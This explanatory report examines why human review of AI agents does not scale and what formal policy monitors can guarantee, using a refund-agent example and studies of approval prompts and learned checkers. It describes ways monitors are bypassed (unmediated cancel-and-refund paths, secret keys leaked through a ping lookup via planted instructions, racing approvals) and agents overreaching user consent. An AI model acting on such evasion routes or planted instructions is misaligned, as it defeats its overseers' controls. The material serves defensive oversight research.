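# Scaling human oversight of AI agents: why it becomes hard and which formal methods have been tried

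## What is an AI agent's action, and what is a machine-checkable policy?

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that carries out a task by operating other software. For example, an agent with the right access can look up a customer's order and issue a refund, rather than only explain how refunds work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists software engineering, healthcare, customer service and autonomous driving among the fields where agents already work and where a wrong step can have irreversible effects.

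People have to supervise such systems, and this is usually called human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the term for every mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The European Union's AI Act makes effective oversight one of its main safeguards. Oversight is difficult to scale because agents act faster, for longer and in greater numbers than people can review. One response is to specify in a formal language what an agent may do and have a program check every action against that specification.

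### How an agent works

Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". A tool is a function that the developers have connected to the model, such as one that searches a database, sends mail, runs code or moves money.

The model produces text, and some of that text is a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format. Ordinary software around the model reads the call and runs it, so the model never accesses the bank account directly. The software then adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit that the developers set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

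An *action* is one tool call with its arguments. Some actions only read information, and others change something in the world. The *trace* is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, actions and tool results.

Every call passes through ordinary software before it takes effect, so the model's proposed action can be checked at that point. A *monitor* is a program outside the model that does this, allowing or blocking each action according to a written policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, uses the older term "reference monitor" and treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs that run on it. A monitor only works if no action can bypass it and if some further conditions, covered later, are met.

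Anthropic also distinguishes agents from what it calls workflows, in which developers fix the order of the steps in code and the model completes individual steps. In an agent, the model decides what to do next, often after seeing the result of the last step, so nobody can predict how many steps there will be. This makes agents useful for open-ended work, but it is also the main reason they are hard to check in advance.

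### A constructed example: the refund agent

This example is invented but ordinary, since Anthropic names issuing refunds as a typical action for a customer-support agent. An online shop gives a model five tools that let it read orders, read customer records, ask a manager for approval, pay refunds and send mail. The shop's policy has three rules.

1. Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval.
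2. Refunds go only to the original payment card.
3. Customer records never leave the company.

A customer writes that a $620 espresso machine arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The agent takes six actions.

| Step | Action | Result | Which rule bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order 4417 | $620, paid with the card ending in 0031 | None |
| 2 | Read the customer's record | Name, home address, phone number, past orders | None: rule 3 restricts sending, not reading |
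| 3 | Ask a manager to approve a $620 refund on order 4417 | Manager approves | None forbids it, but rule 1 will depend on it |
| 4 | Refund $620 to the card ending in 0031 | Payment goes out | Rules 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Mail the customer's record to the courier with a damage claim | Monitor blocks it | Rule 3 |
| 6 | Mail the customer that the refund is on its way | Mail goes out | Rule 3, depending on what counts as a record |

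To check rule 2 at step 4, the monitor only needs to compare the card number in the refund call with the one on the order. To check rule 1, it has to look back along the trace to step 3, because the refund call doesn't show whether a manager approved the refund. If steps 3 and 4 were swapped, the agent would take the same six actions but break rule 1.

Step 6 may break rule 3, although the table was written on the assumption that it is harmless. The customer's mailbox is outside the company, and the confirmation message presumably contains a name and an order number. If "customer record" means any field from the customer database, sending that message breaks the rule. Someone has to decide what the term covers before a program can check the rule.

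The trace also has to contain the facts the policy needs. If the shop's log kept the names of the tools but not their arguments, no program could check rule 2 from it, however expressive the policy language. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tried formal rules on existing agent-security benchmarks and similarly concluded that the value of such checks depended as much on what the trace recorded as on what the language could express.

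### Where a person can stand

So far the only person in the example is a manager who approves one refund. People usually occupy one of three places in such a system, but the vocabulary for them ("in the loop", "on the loop") is muddled. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) clarifies it by cause and effect, based on what happens if the person does nothing.

One form of oversight requires a person to approve each action. The agent's software shows an *approval prompt*, a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs. A refund, for example, waits until the manager responds. Baum and Laux call this person a gate, which is what they mean by "in the loop". Agents commonly work this way, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the person answering the prompt is often the one who gave the agent its task, which blurs the line between user and overseer.

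Now suppose that a clerk watches the refunds on a screen and can press a button to stop them. The clerk is "on the loop", and the money goes out even if the clerk is at lunch. An established scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the human has a limited time to veto" on neighbouring levels, as if one were only slightly more automatic than the other. Baum and Laux think that this hides a difference in kind, and they seem right, because if the human doesn't respond, the computer does nothing in the first case but acts in the second.

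The remaining option is to review actions after they take effect. If a reviewer reading the log on Friday finds a bad refund from Tuesday, the money has gone, and the reviewer can only change how the agent handles later refunds. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied this kind of review, with tutors reading students' chats with an AI system and giving feedback on its answers. If the shop instead holds all refunds until five o'clock for a clerk to check, Baum and Laux do not count that as review after the fact, because the clerk can still stop any of them.

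*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides human oversight slightly differently. Its third position is "over the loop", where people set objectives and review overall performance. It notes that for agents this requires a record of actions as well as predictions. It also calls approving each action in a long task impossible by construction. That is a strong claim, and the evidence on approval prompts needs its own section.

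A written policy falls outside these places because nobody needs to be present when it takes effect. It fits a separate category that Baum and Laux call anticipatory, in which people set the limits before the system acts. Their example is the emergency brake of a self-driving car. No passenger could intervene in time, but someone can adjust the thresholds at which the brake triggers. On their account, this differs from ordinary design mainly because people keep watching how the system behaves and revise the limits, so a policy that the shop writes once and never revisits would not qualify.

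### Rules with an exact meaning

A policy is *machine-checkable* when a program can decide whether an action obeys it. "Treat customers fairly" is not machine-checkable, because two honest people can disagree about whether a particular refund obeys it. To make a policy checkable, people write it in a formal language, which has a fixed grammar and an exact meaning for every expression, so the verdict does not depend on who reads it.

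Such checkers are on the market. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, released one for general use in March 2026, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced. Customers write their rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, and the checker stands between the agent and its tools. The worked example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* happens to be a refund tool. Its rule permits a refund when the user is "John" and when

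`context.input.amount < 500`

This condition compares the amount in the tool call's arguments with 500, which requires no interpretation. The checker allows the call if a permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. Otherwise it refuses the call, even if no rule matches.

Cedar returns the same answer whenever it receives the same request, whatever happened in between, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). A second language model that judges whether a refund looks reasonable can give a different verdict from run to run. But a few lines of ordinary code with an if-statement would be just as repeatable as Cedar. The larger benefit of giving rules an exact meaning is that other programs can examine them before any agent runs. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes checks that flag any rule permitting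 too much or containing a condition that nothing could satisfy.

Cedar doesn't take past events into account, which is a problem for the shop's first rule because it depends on the manager's earlier approval. AWS added a second language, Dogwood, for rules of that kind. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* lets an agent sell shares only if somebody approved a sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the previous hour. The shop's first rule is similar, but for refunds.

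*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says this kind of enforcement needs a language with precise semantics and a well-defined vocabulary of actions for the rules to refer to. The refund agent's actions are easy to define because it has only five tools, whose arguments are mostly numbers. This is harder for an agent with a web browser or a command line, which can combine tools and visit addresses that no one thought to list. Some words can't be defined this precisely, such as the paper's examples "sensitive" and "harmful", because their meaning depends on context. "Customer record" is easier to define, since the shop can list database fields, but it might list the wrong ones.

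### Checking in advance and checking at runtime

Dantas and colleagues write the agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), and the rule as a formula φ. Checking the plan means determining whether π ⊨ φ, which reads "the plan satisfies the rule". A program can run this check at different times, and how useful the result is depends on the timing.

Checking a policy before the agent starts requires a complete plan or flowchart. Suppose the shop had built a workflow instead of an agent, with a flowchart of every permitted step. A program could follow each path and confirm that none reaches a refund above $500 before a manager approves it. This would show that every future run complies with the policy. The refund agent has no complete plan or flowchart, because it chooses step 4 after seeing the result of step 3.

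Alternatively, the program can check each action at runtime, as the monitor does, after the run has started but just before the action takes effect. Runtime checking can handle an agent that improvises, but it can't predict what the agent will do later. At step 2, the monitor lets the agent read the customer's record, with no way to predict that the agent will try to mail it out at step 5. Computer scientists call the general technique of checking a trace against a formal specification *runtime verification*. It is much older than language-model agents.

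A program can also check the finished trace. This helps with audits and with improving the agent, but it is too late to prevent the actions the trace records.

Of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, 15 check before execution, 8 at runtime and 6 afterwards, while the rest have no definite time of checking. These counts are rough, because when the team repeated its search in September 2026, it found ten eligible papers that the first search should have caught. Dantas and colleagues also observe that most of the work on checking before execution needs a finite, predefined workflow, so it applies less directly to free-running agents than its share of the literature might suggest.

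### Intent, policy and behaviour

What the people at the shop want (their *intent*), what the policy permits and what the agent does are easy to confuse. The monitor compares the agent's actions with the policy. It has no access to the people's intent beyond what they managed to write into the rules.

In AWS's refund example, the Cedar rule doesn't quite match the plain-English requirement. The requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule tests for an amount below 500. The checker therefore applies the rule correctly when it refuses a refund of exactly $500, even though the requirement allows it. The stakes are trivial, but the mismatch occurs in a one-line rule in the vendor's own teaching material.

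In step 5 of the refund agent's trace, the agent tried to mail a customer's record to the courier, an outside company. Rule 3 forbids that, so the monitor blocked it. This was probably only partly what the shop wanted. The courier has no reason to see the customer's past orders, but it may well need the delivery address to process the claim. Whoever wrote rule 3 was probably thinking about leaks, not about claims for broken espresso machines.

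The monitor can also allow an action that nobody at the shop would want. For example, a customer who has already received a free replacement might ask for $480 back on the original card. The monitor would allow the refund because the amount is under the limit, the card is the right one and no record leaves the company.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which argues for enforcement outside the model, acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what users and administrators intended. It lists verifying this as an open research problem. A vendor could truthfully report that an agent never broke its policy even if the agent's log contained the $480 refund.

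## Why can people not review every action?

Every approval prompt takes up some of a person's time, so the cost of review grows with the number of agents and with their speed. A rough estimate of the staff needed is:

`reviewers = agents × actions per hour × share sent to a person × minutes per review ÷ 60`

Suppose the shop runs 100 refund agents that each take 60 actions an hour, and it sends one action in ten to a person, who needs a minute to decide. The agents take 6,000 actions an hour, so people must review 600 of them. That is 600 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy ten reviewers without a break. Checking every action would take 100 reviewers, one per agent, and the shop could employ that many clerks to process the refunds without agents.

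The shop bought the agents for their number and speed, so it will probably try to shorten each review. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on accuracy in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Their 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw only a short description of the action took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55% of the bad requests. People who also saw the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps took 38.6 seconds and approved 32.5%. At those speeds, the shop would need about three reviewers if they saw only the short description and between six and seven if they also saw the instructions and log, but the smaller team would approve more than half of the bad requests.

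The formula also uses averages, but prompts don't arrive evenly. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, estimated that one operator helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It warned that such averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long waits can be. The shop's ten reviewers would be busy 100% of the time, so they would have no spare time to clear a backlog.

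### How many robots one person can run

Robotics researchers have a measure for this problem, called fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can operate at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding military robot swarms, credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich (2003) and takes its terms from Crandall and colleagues (2005):

`fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT`

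Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to deal with it. Each of the shop's agents works for ten minutes between prompts and then needs one minute of a reviewer's time, so fan-out is (10 + 1) ÷ 1 = 11 agents per person. A hundred agents need about nine reviewers instead of ten, because agents pause while they wait for an answer and so produce slightly fewer prompts.

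Values from robotics are of the same order or lower. In pilot tests for *FleetScape* (2026), a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and taking manual control took about 38 seconds. If every intervention took that long, one person could manage about seven drones. *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 for a search robot that could plan its own route to a goal and 1.66 for one that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes simulations by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

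These numbers probably overstate how many software agents one person can supervise. Neglect time makes sense for a robot that gradually drifts off course when unwatched, but a software agent can make an irreversible payment one second after the reviewer turns to another screen. Fan-out is an estimate of how many agents a person can keep working, which may be far more than the number they can watch closely enough to catch mistakes in time.

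### How much agents do in 2026

Agents now take on tasks that would fill a person's day. The organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The model succeeds at tasks of that length only about half the time, and the figure doesn't mean that it runs unattended for 16 hours or should be allowed to.

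Actual running times are shorter but growing. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* covers Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. In its longest sessions, the time it worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models can't be the only reason.

The best evidence of what happens to reviewers comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. By April 2026 the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number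 of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many requests, and the median request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of the company's pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. Anthropic seems to have reached the same limit on reviewers' attention, since The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there.

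It is less clear whether this did any harm. The merge rate stayed roughly flat and the share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which was unusually well placed to benefit from AI. Its engineers could reverse a bad change after merging it, whereas the shop can't take back money that has left its account.

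### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve individual actions. The new default, "auto mode", sends risky tool calls to a *learned checker*, a second AI model that judges actions without a formal guarantee. The change applied to new sessions on individual and team plans, while large companies had to opt in. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

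To justify the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

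The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The learned checker blocked 937, or 89.0%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that the checker had allowed, so letting either one stop a command would have raised the total only slightly, to 943, or 89.6%.

People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same.

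Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole task. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off prompts, either by bypassing permissions or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from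 a live database.

### How much weight the results can bear

Anthropic studied its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions because, by its own account, business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a developer who sees a destructive command in a throwaway environment may reasonably click "allow". The same people would probably catch more than 13.6% on their own machines.

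Other experiments have found people more alert. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. But more than a third of the prompts they saw were for actions that should be refused, each prompt described the action in plain language, and they spent less than two and a half minutes in total making decisions. Someone who supervises a real agent for hours will mostly see harmless requests, which is closer to the situation in Anthropic's study.

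The 97% approval rate shows little by itself. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so vendors shouldn't read it as trust in the agent. The contrast with plans is more informative because it suggests that the same users object when they have something worth judging. But many of the 39% of plans they rejected were presumably just bad ideas about how to write the code.

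The decline from 17% to 5% also calls for caution because each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the command, and people who approve or reject quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

The comparison of real sessions is the weakest part. Users choose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review actions personally when they make high-stakes changes to production systems. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, so a gap could appear even if both methods worked equally well. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

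It is uncertain exactly how often human reviewers fail, but even under nearly ideal conditions, Yan's participants let through four in ten of the actions they should have stopped.

### False alarms and misses of the learned checker

The 89% means little without the rate of false alarms, because a checker that blocked every command would have caught 100% of those in the August study. The August announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but an earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), does. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

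It reaches this figure in two stages. A fast first pass errs on the side of blocking and flags 8.5% of harmless calls. A second pass reasons about each flagged call and allows most of them. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't see tool results either, because these may contain planted instructions.

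Suppose six of the shop's 6,000 actions an hour are dangerous. At these rates, the checker would stop five and let one through, using the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on real cases. It would also block about 24 harmless actions, so roughly five out of six blocks would be false alarms. If a person spent a minute on every block, that would take half of one reviewer's time instead of ten full-time reviewers. In practice it takes less, because the agent usually receives the refusal and tries another way. Auto mode calls in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

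The miss rate depends heavily on what the checker has to judge:

| Test | Cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands planted in the August study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Claude Code's own real overreach, March post | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside, March post | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an outside safety company, after Anthropic had improved the checker | Three datasets | 7% |

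The 17% is probably the most relevant of these because it comes from actions an agent really tried to take for a user. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

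Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, another outside company, to test auto mode against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on those models succeeded even with permissions bypassed and no additional safeguards, so there was little for the checker to stop. The effect of automatic review is easier to see in the test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

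Learned checkers did worse in an independent comparison. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran six existing safety systems, including auto mode, on programming tasks with hidden dangers. Harm still occurred in 14.8% to 21.2% of the tasks on one benchmark, and in 35.3% to 94.1% on another, where the researchers had hidden the harmful code inside a tool that the agent was asked to run. The results don't transfer directly to Anthropic's product, because Wu and colleagues used a different model as auto mode's checker.

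The failures happen because the same command can do different things in different projects. The command `make clean` runs whatever is in the project's build file, so it may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that first runs the command in an isolated copy, then shows a learned checker what changed. This reduced harm to 6.7% and 7.8% of tasks on the two benchmarks, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions on the second. The method works for files because the system can restore them, but the shop can't test actions on its customers' bank accounts this way because it has no isolated copy of them.

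### Why attention fails

Part of the human failure is a decline in vigilance, which means that people notice less the longer they watch for something rare. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reviews research on permission prompts and reports that repeated warnings get less attention over time, which fits the decline that Anthropic saw. (*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) is itself a study of how developers work with coding agents.)

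A visible failure can make people check an agent's work more carefully, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were visible because they made the automatic tests fail. Others were hidden: they passed the tests, and people could notice them only by looking closely. When a hidden fault came directly after a visible one, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases, compared with 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups are small, and across all tasks an earlier visible failure made no difference, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

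Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. It can make people feel careful when they are not. Participants in the same experiment knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Trained professionals show this bias too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time even though the information they needed to catch the problem was available.

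Reviewers' skills may also fade, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises it, automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while taking away the practice that kept them good at it. Someone who has only ever approved an agent's refunds may miss an odd one that a clerk who has handled thousands would recognise.

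*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's point to agents and adds that training could reinforce the problem. Developers often train and evaluate models on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write smooth summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

People may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the two differ because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of a plan that the user hasn't followed. That distinction is fair, but there is still little evidence that agents in particular erode skill, and much of it comes from self-reports and research on other kinds of automation. The evidence that skill matters is stronger.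 In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 16.7%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Reviews can fail even when people pay attention, because prompts often leave out what they need to know. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format it found. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 incident reports it examined. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains.

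### Harm that no single action shows

Even an alert, skilled reviewer can miss harm that isn't visible in the action on the screen. Suppose the refund agent copies the customer's whole record into a file called `damage_claim.pdf` and, four steps later, asks to send that file to the courier. The courier is a known business partner, and the file name looks normal. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have to remember or look up where the file's contents came from.

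Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative failure, in which a permitted action completes a forbidden sequence. In their example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A planted instruction leads it to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and it then asks to send the report to the auditor, an approved recipient.

They built a prompt for such cases that shows the user's original instruction, the exact action, and one sentence on what the action would do given the earlier steps, such as that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. People who saw this prompt approved 24.2% of the bad requests, compared with 55% with the ordinary prompt. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

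Most of the improvement seems to come from the facts themselves, because the plain log contained the same facts and already brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%. It is uncertain whether the new prompt improves on the log. The adjusted estimate favours the prompt by 7.9 percentage points, but the range includes no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with both, approving 7 of 30 with each. A program that keeps a record of the steps doesn't have this trouble, and a later section covers rules over whole traces.

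### The case for keeping people in review

The learned checker's most common mistake is misjudging whether the user consented, which the user knows but the checker has to infer. Anthropic says that auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and that someone who carefully reviews each action might be worse off switching to it. A person may also notice problems that no rule covers, such as the shop's $480 refund to a customer who has already received a free replacement.

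Experienced users seem to have found a compromise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that they let Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, they have moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop". This suits work that a person can watch and undo, but not a payment that goes out before anyone can stop it.

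Better design can also make the remaining reviews more effective, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists many options. A reviewer can record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or check a finished batch of related actions together. Employers can rotate staff, enforce breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and assign approvals to people who don't benefit from them. They can also plant known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them, much as Anthropic's vendor did. The paper also lists drawbacks: monitoring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and users may dislike tools that make them think harder.

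Few of these measures have been tried on people who supervise agents, but Dissanayake and colleagues found one encouraging hint. Their participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. Participants fixed 27.8% of hidden faults in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and participants' confidence hardly changed.

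Filtering the prompts is a more obvious remedy, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions about those that remain. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model handled eight harmless actions by itself and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven actions 46.1% of the time. A later section covers how to choose which decisions need a person's attention.

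Yan also let a third group write their own rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose whether the assistant could always do it, never do it or had to ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, less than the group that reviewed each action individually. Of the 148 such actions that went through, participants had personally approved 133. The study hardly tested the rules, because most of them still required the participant to decide.

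## What can a machine-checked policy guarantee, and on what conditions?

A written policy lets people make decisions in advance, when no agent is waiting for an answer. The shop's managers can argue about the $500 limit for a week, ask a lawyer and test it on last year's refunds. A program then applies the limit to all 6,000 actions an hour, without the fatigue that would affect a human reviewer.

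*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for this approach from the tradition of computer security. The argument does not depend on how the model behaves. The monitor blocks a forbidden refund whether the agent attempts it because a customer tricked it, because it misread the order or because it has a goal of its own. The shop can also switch to a newer model without redoing the argument.

The paper claims three further advantages for explicit policies. People can explain a verdict by pointing to a rule. Analysts can check the rules and the monitor against a specification, which goes further than testing them on known attacks. Finally, tightening a policy has predictable effects, which retraining a model does not guarantee. For example, if the shop lowers its limit from $500 to $300, every refund that needed approval before still needs it.

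Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that if the same inputs always produce the same verdict, an auditor can rerun any decision from the log and confirm it. An auditor can't do this with a learned checker, because its verdict may differ the second time.

### A guarantee with premises

The monitor's guarantee depends on three premises:

1. **Complete mediation:** every action that the policy covers passes through the monitor before it takes effect.
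2. **Faithful observation:** the facts given to the monitor describe what really happened.
3. **A correct monitor:** the program computes the verdict that the policy prescribes, and the agent can't tamper with it.

If all three hold, no action that the policy forbids takes effect. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a version of this, and a computer has checked the proof. The central theorem is short:

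`for every finite P:  Run_C(P) ⊨ C`

Here P is a sequence of actions that the agent proposes, C is the policy, and Run_C(P) is what remains after the monitor removes the actions it refuses. The theorem covers every P, including one that an attacker dictates in full. Such proofs rely on how the monitor builds the history. It starts with an empty history, which complies with the policy, and adds an action only if the longer history still complies, so the history never violates the policy.

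The theorem is about a mathematical function, not the software the shop runs, so the paper adds the condition that the deployed system must implement that function faithfully. According to the paper, people have to trust the monitor's code, the points where the system intercepts actions, and the policy itself, but not the model.

The shop cares about unwanted actions, which may differ from forbidden ones. To conclude that no unwanted action takes effect, it must also assume that the policy forbids everything the people at the shop don't want. A policy that forbids all actions meets this condition, but it makes the agent useless. The shop also needs the policy to permit useful work, and most of the difficulty comes from meeting both requirements.

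### What happens when a premise fails

Suppose the shop also gives the agent a tool that cancels orders, and the shop's payment provider automatically refunds cancelled orders. The monitor checks only the refund tool, so the agent can now pay out $2,000 by cancelling an order, without asking a manager, and the monitor's log will show no violation. Mediation has failed because someone overlooked that cancelling an order also triggers a refund.

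The computer scientist Fred Schneider warned in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a rule about sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send one, and some of those ways are hard to find. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case from Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out but ran `ping` without asking. `ping` tests whether another computer responds, and it first uses the computer's name to look up its address. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent put secret keys into that name, so that the lookup sent them to the attacker.

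Timing can also defeat mediation. If the agent issues two refund calls at once, both relying on a single approval from a manager, a monitor that checks both before recording either will let both through. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore requires the system to present simultaneous calls to the monitor in some order. The monitor in *Agenra* (2026) uses up an approval before the tool runs, so none would be left for the second refund.

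Observation can fail even when the call goes through the monitor and the monitor compares the data correctly, because someone may have changed that data. To enforce rule 2, the monitor compares the card in the refund call with the card on the order. If customers can edit the card on an old order through their account page, a thief who takes over an account can put a new card on the order and have the customer's refund sent to it.

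In *Agenra*, mathematical proofs cover the monitor's decision-making core, but people still have to trust the code that translates tool calls for it, the labels on data sources, the behaviour of outside tools and the reviewers. The monitor checks that an approval exists and hasn't been used, but not whether the manager judged correctly. A manager who clicks "approve" out of habit satisfies rule 1, so policies that rely on approvals are still subject to the problems with human attention.

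The monitor itself can contain a mistake. If a programmer stores amounts as text, the computer compares them alphabetically. "1000" comes before "500" because 1 comes before 5, so a $1,000 refund counts as under a $500 limit. Tests that used only three-digit amounts would miss the error. Proofs are good at catching mistakes like this, which is why *Agenra* runs its core in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about programs.

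Schneider also requires the monitor to be isolated from the agent, because even correct code isn't enough if the agent can change the monitor's rules or memory. The shop must also decide what happens when the monitor crashes. Kaptein and colleagues think that wherever regulation requires the guarantee, the only acceptable default is to block everything until the monitor recovers.

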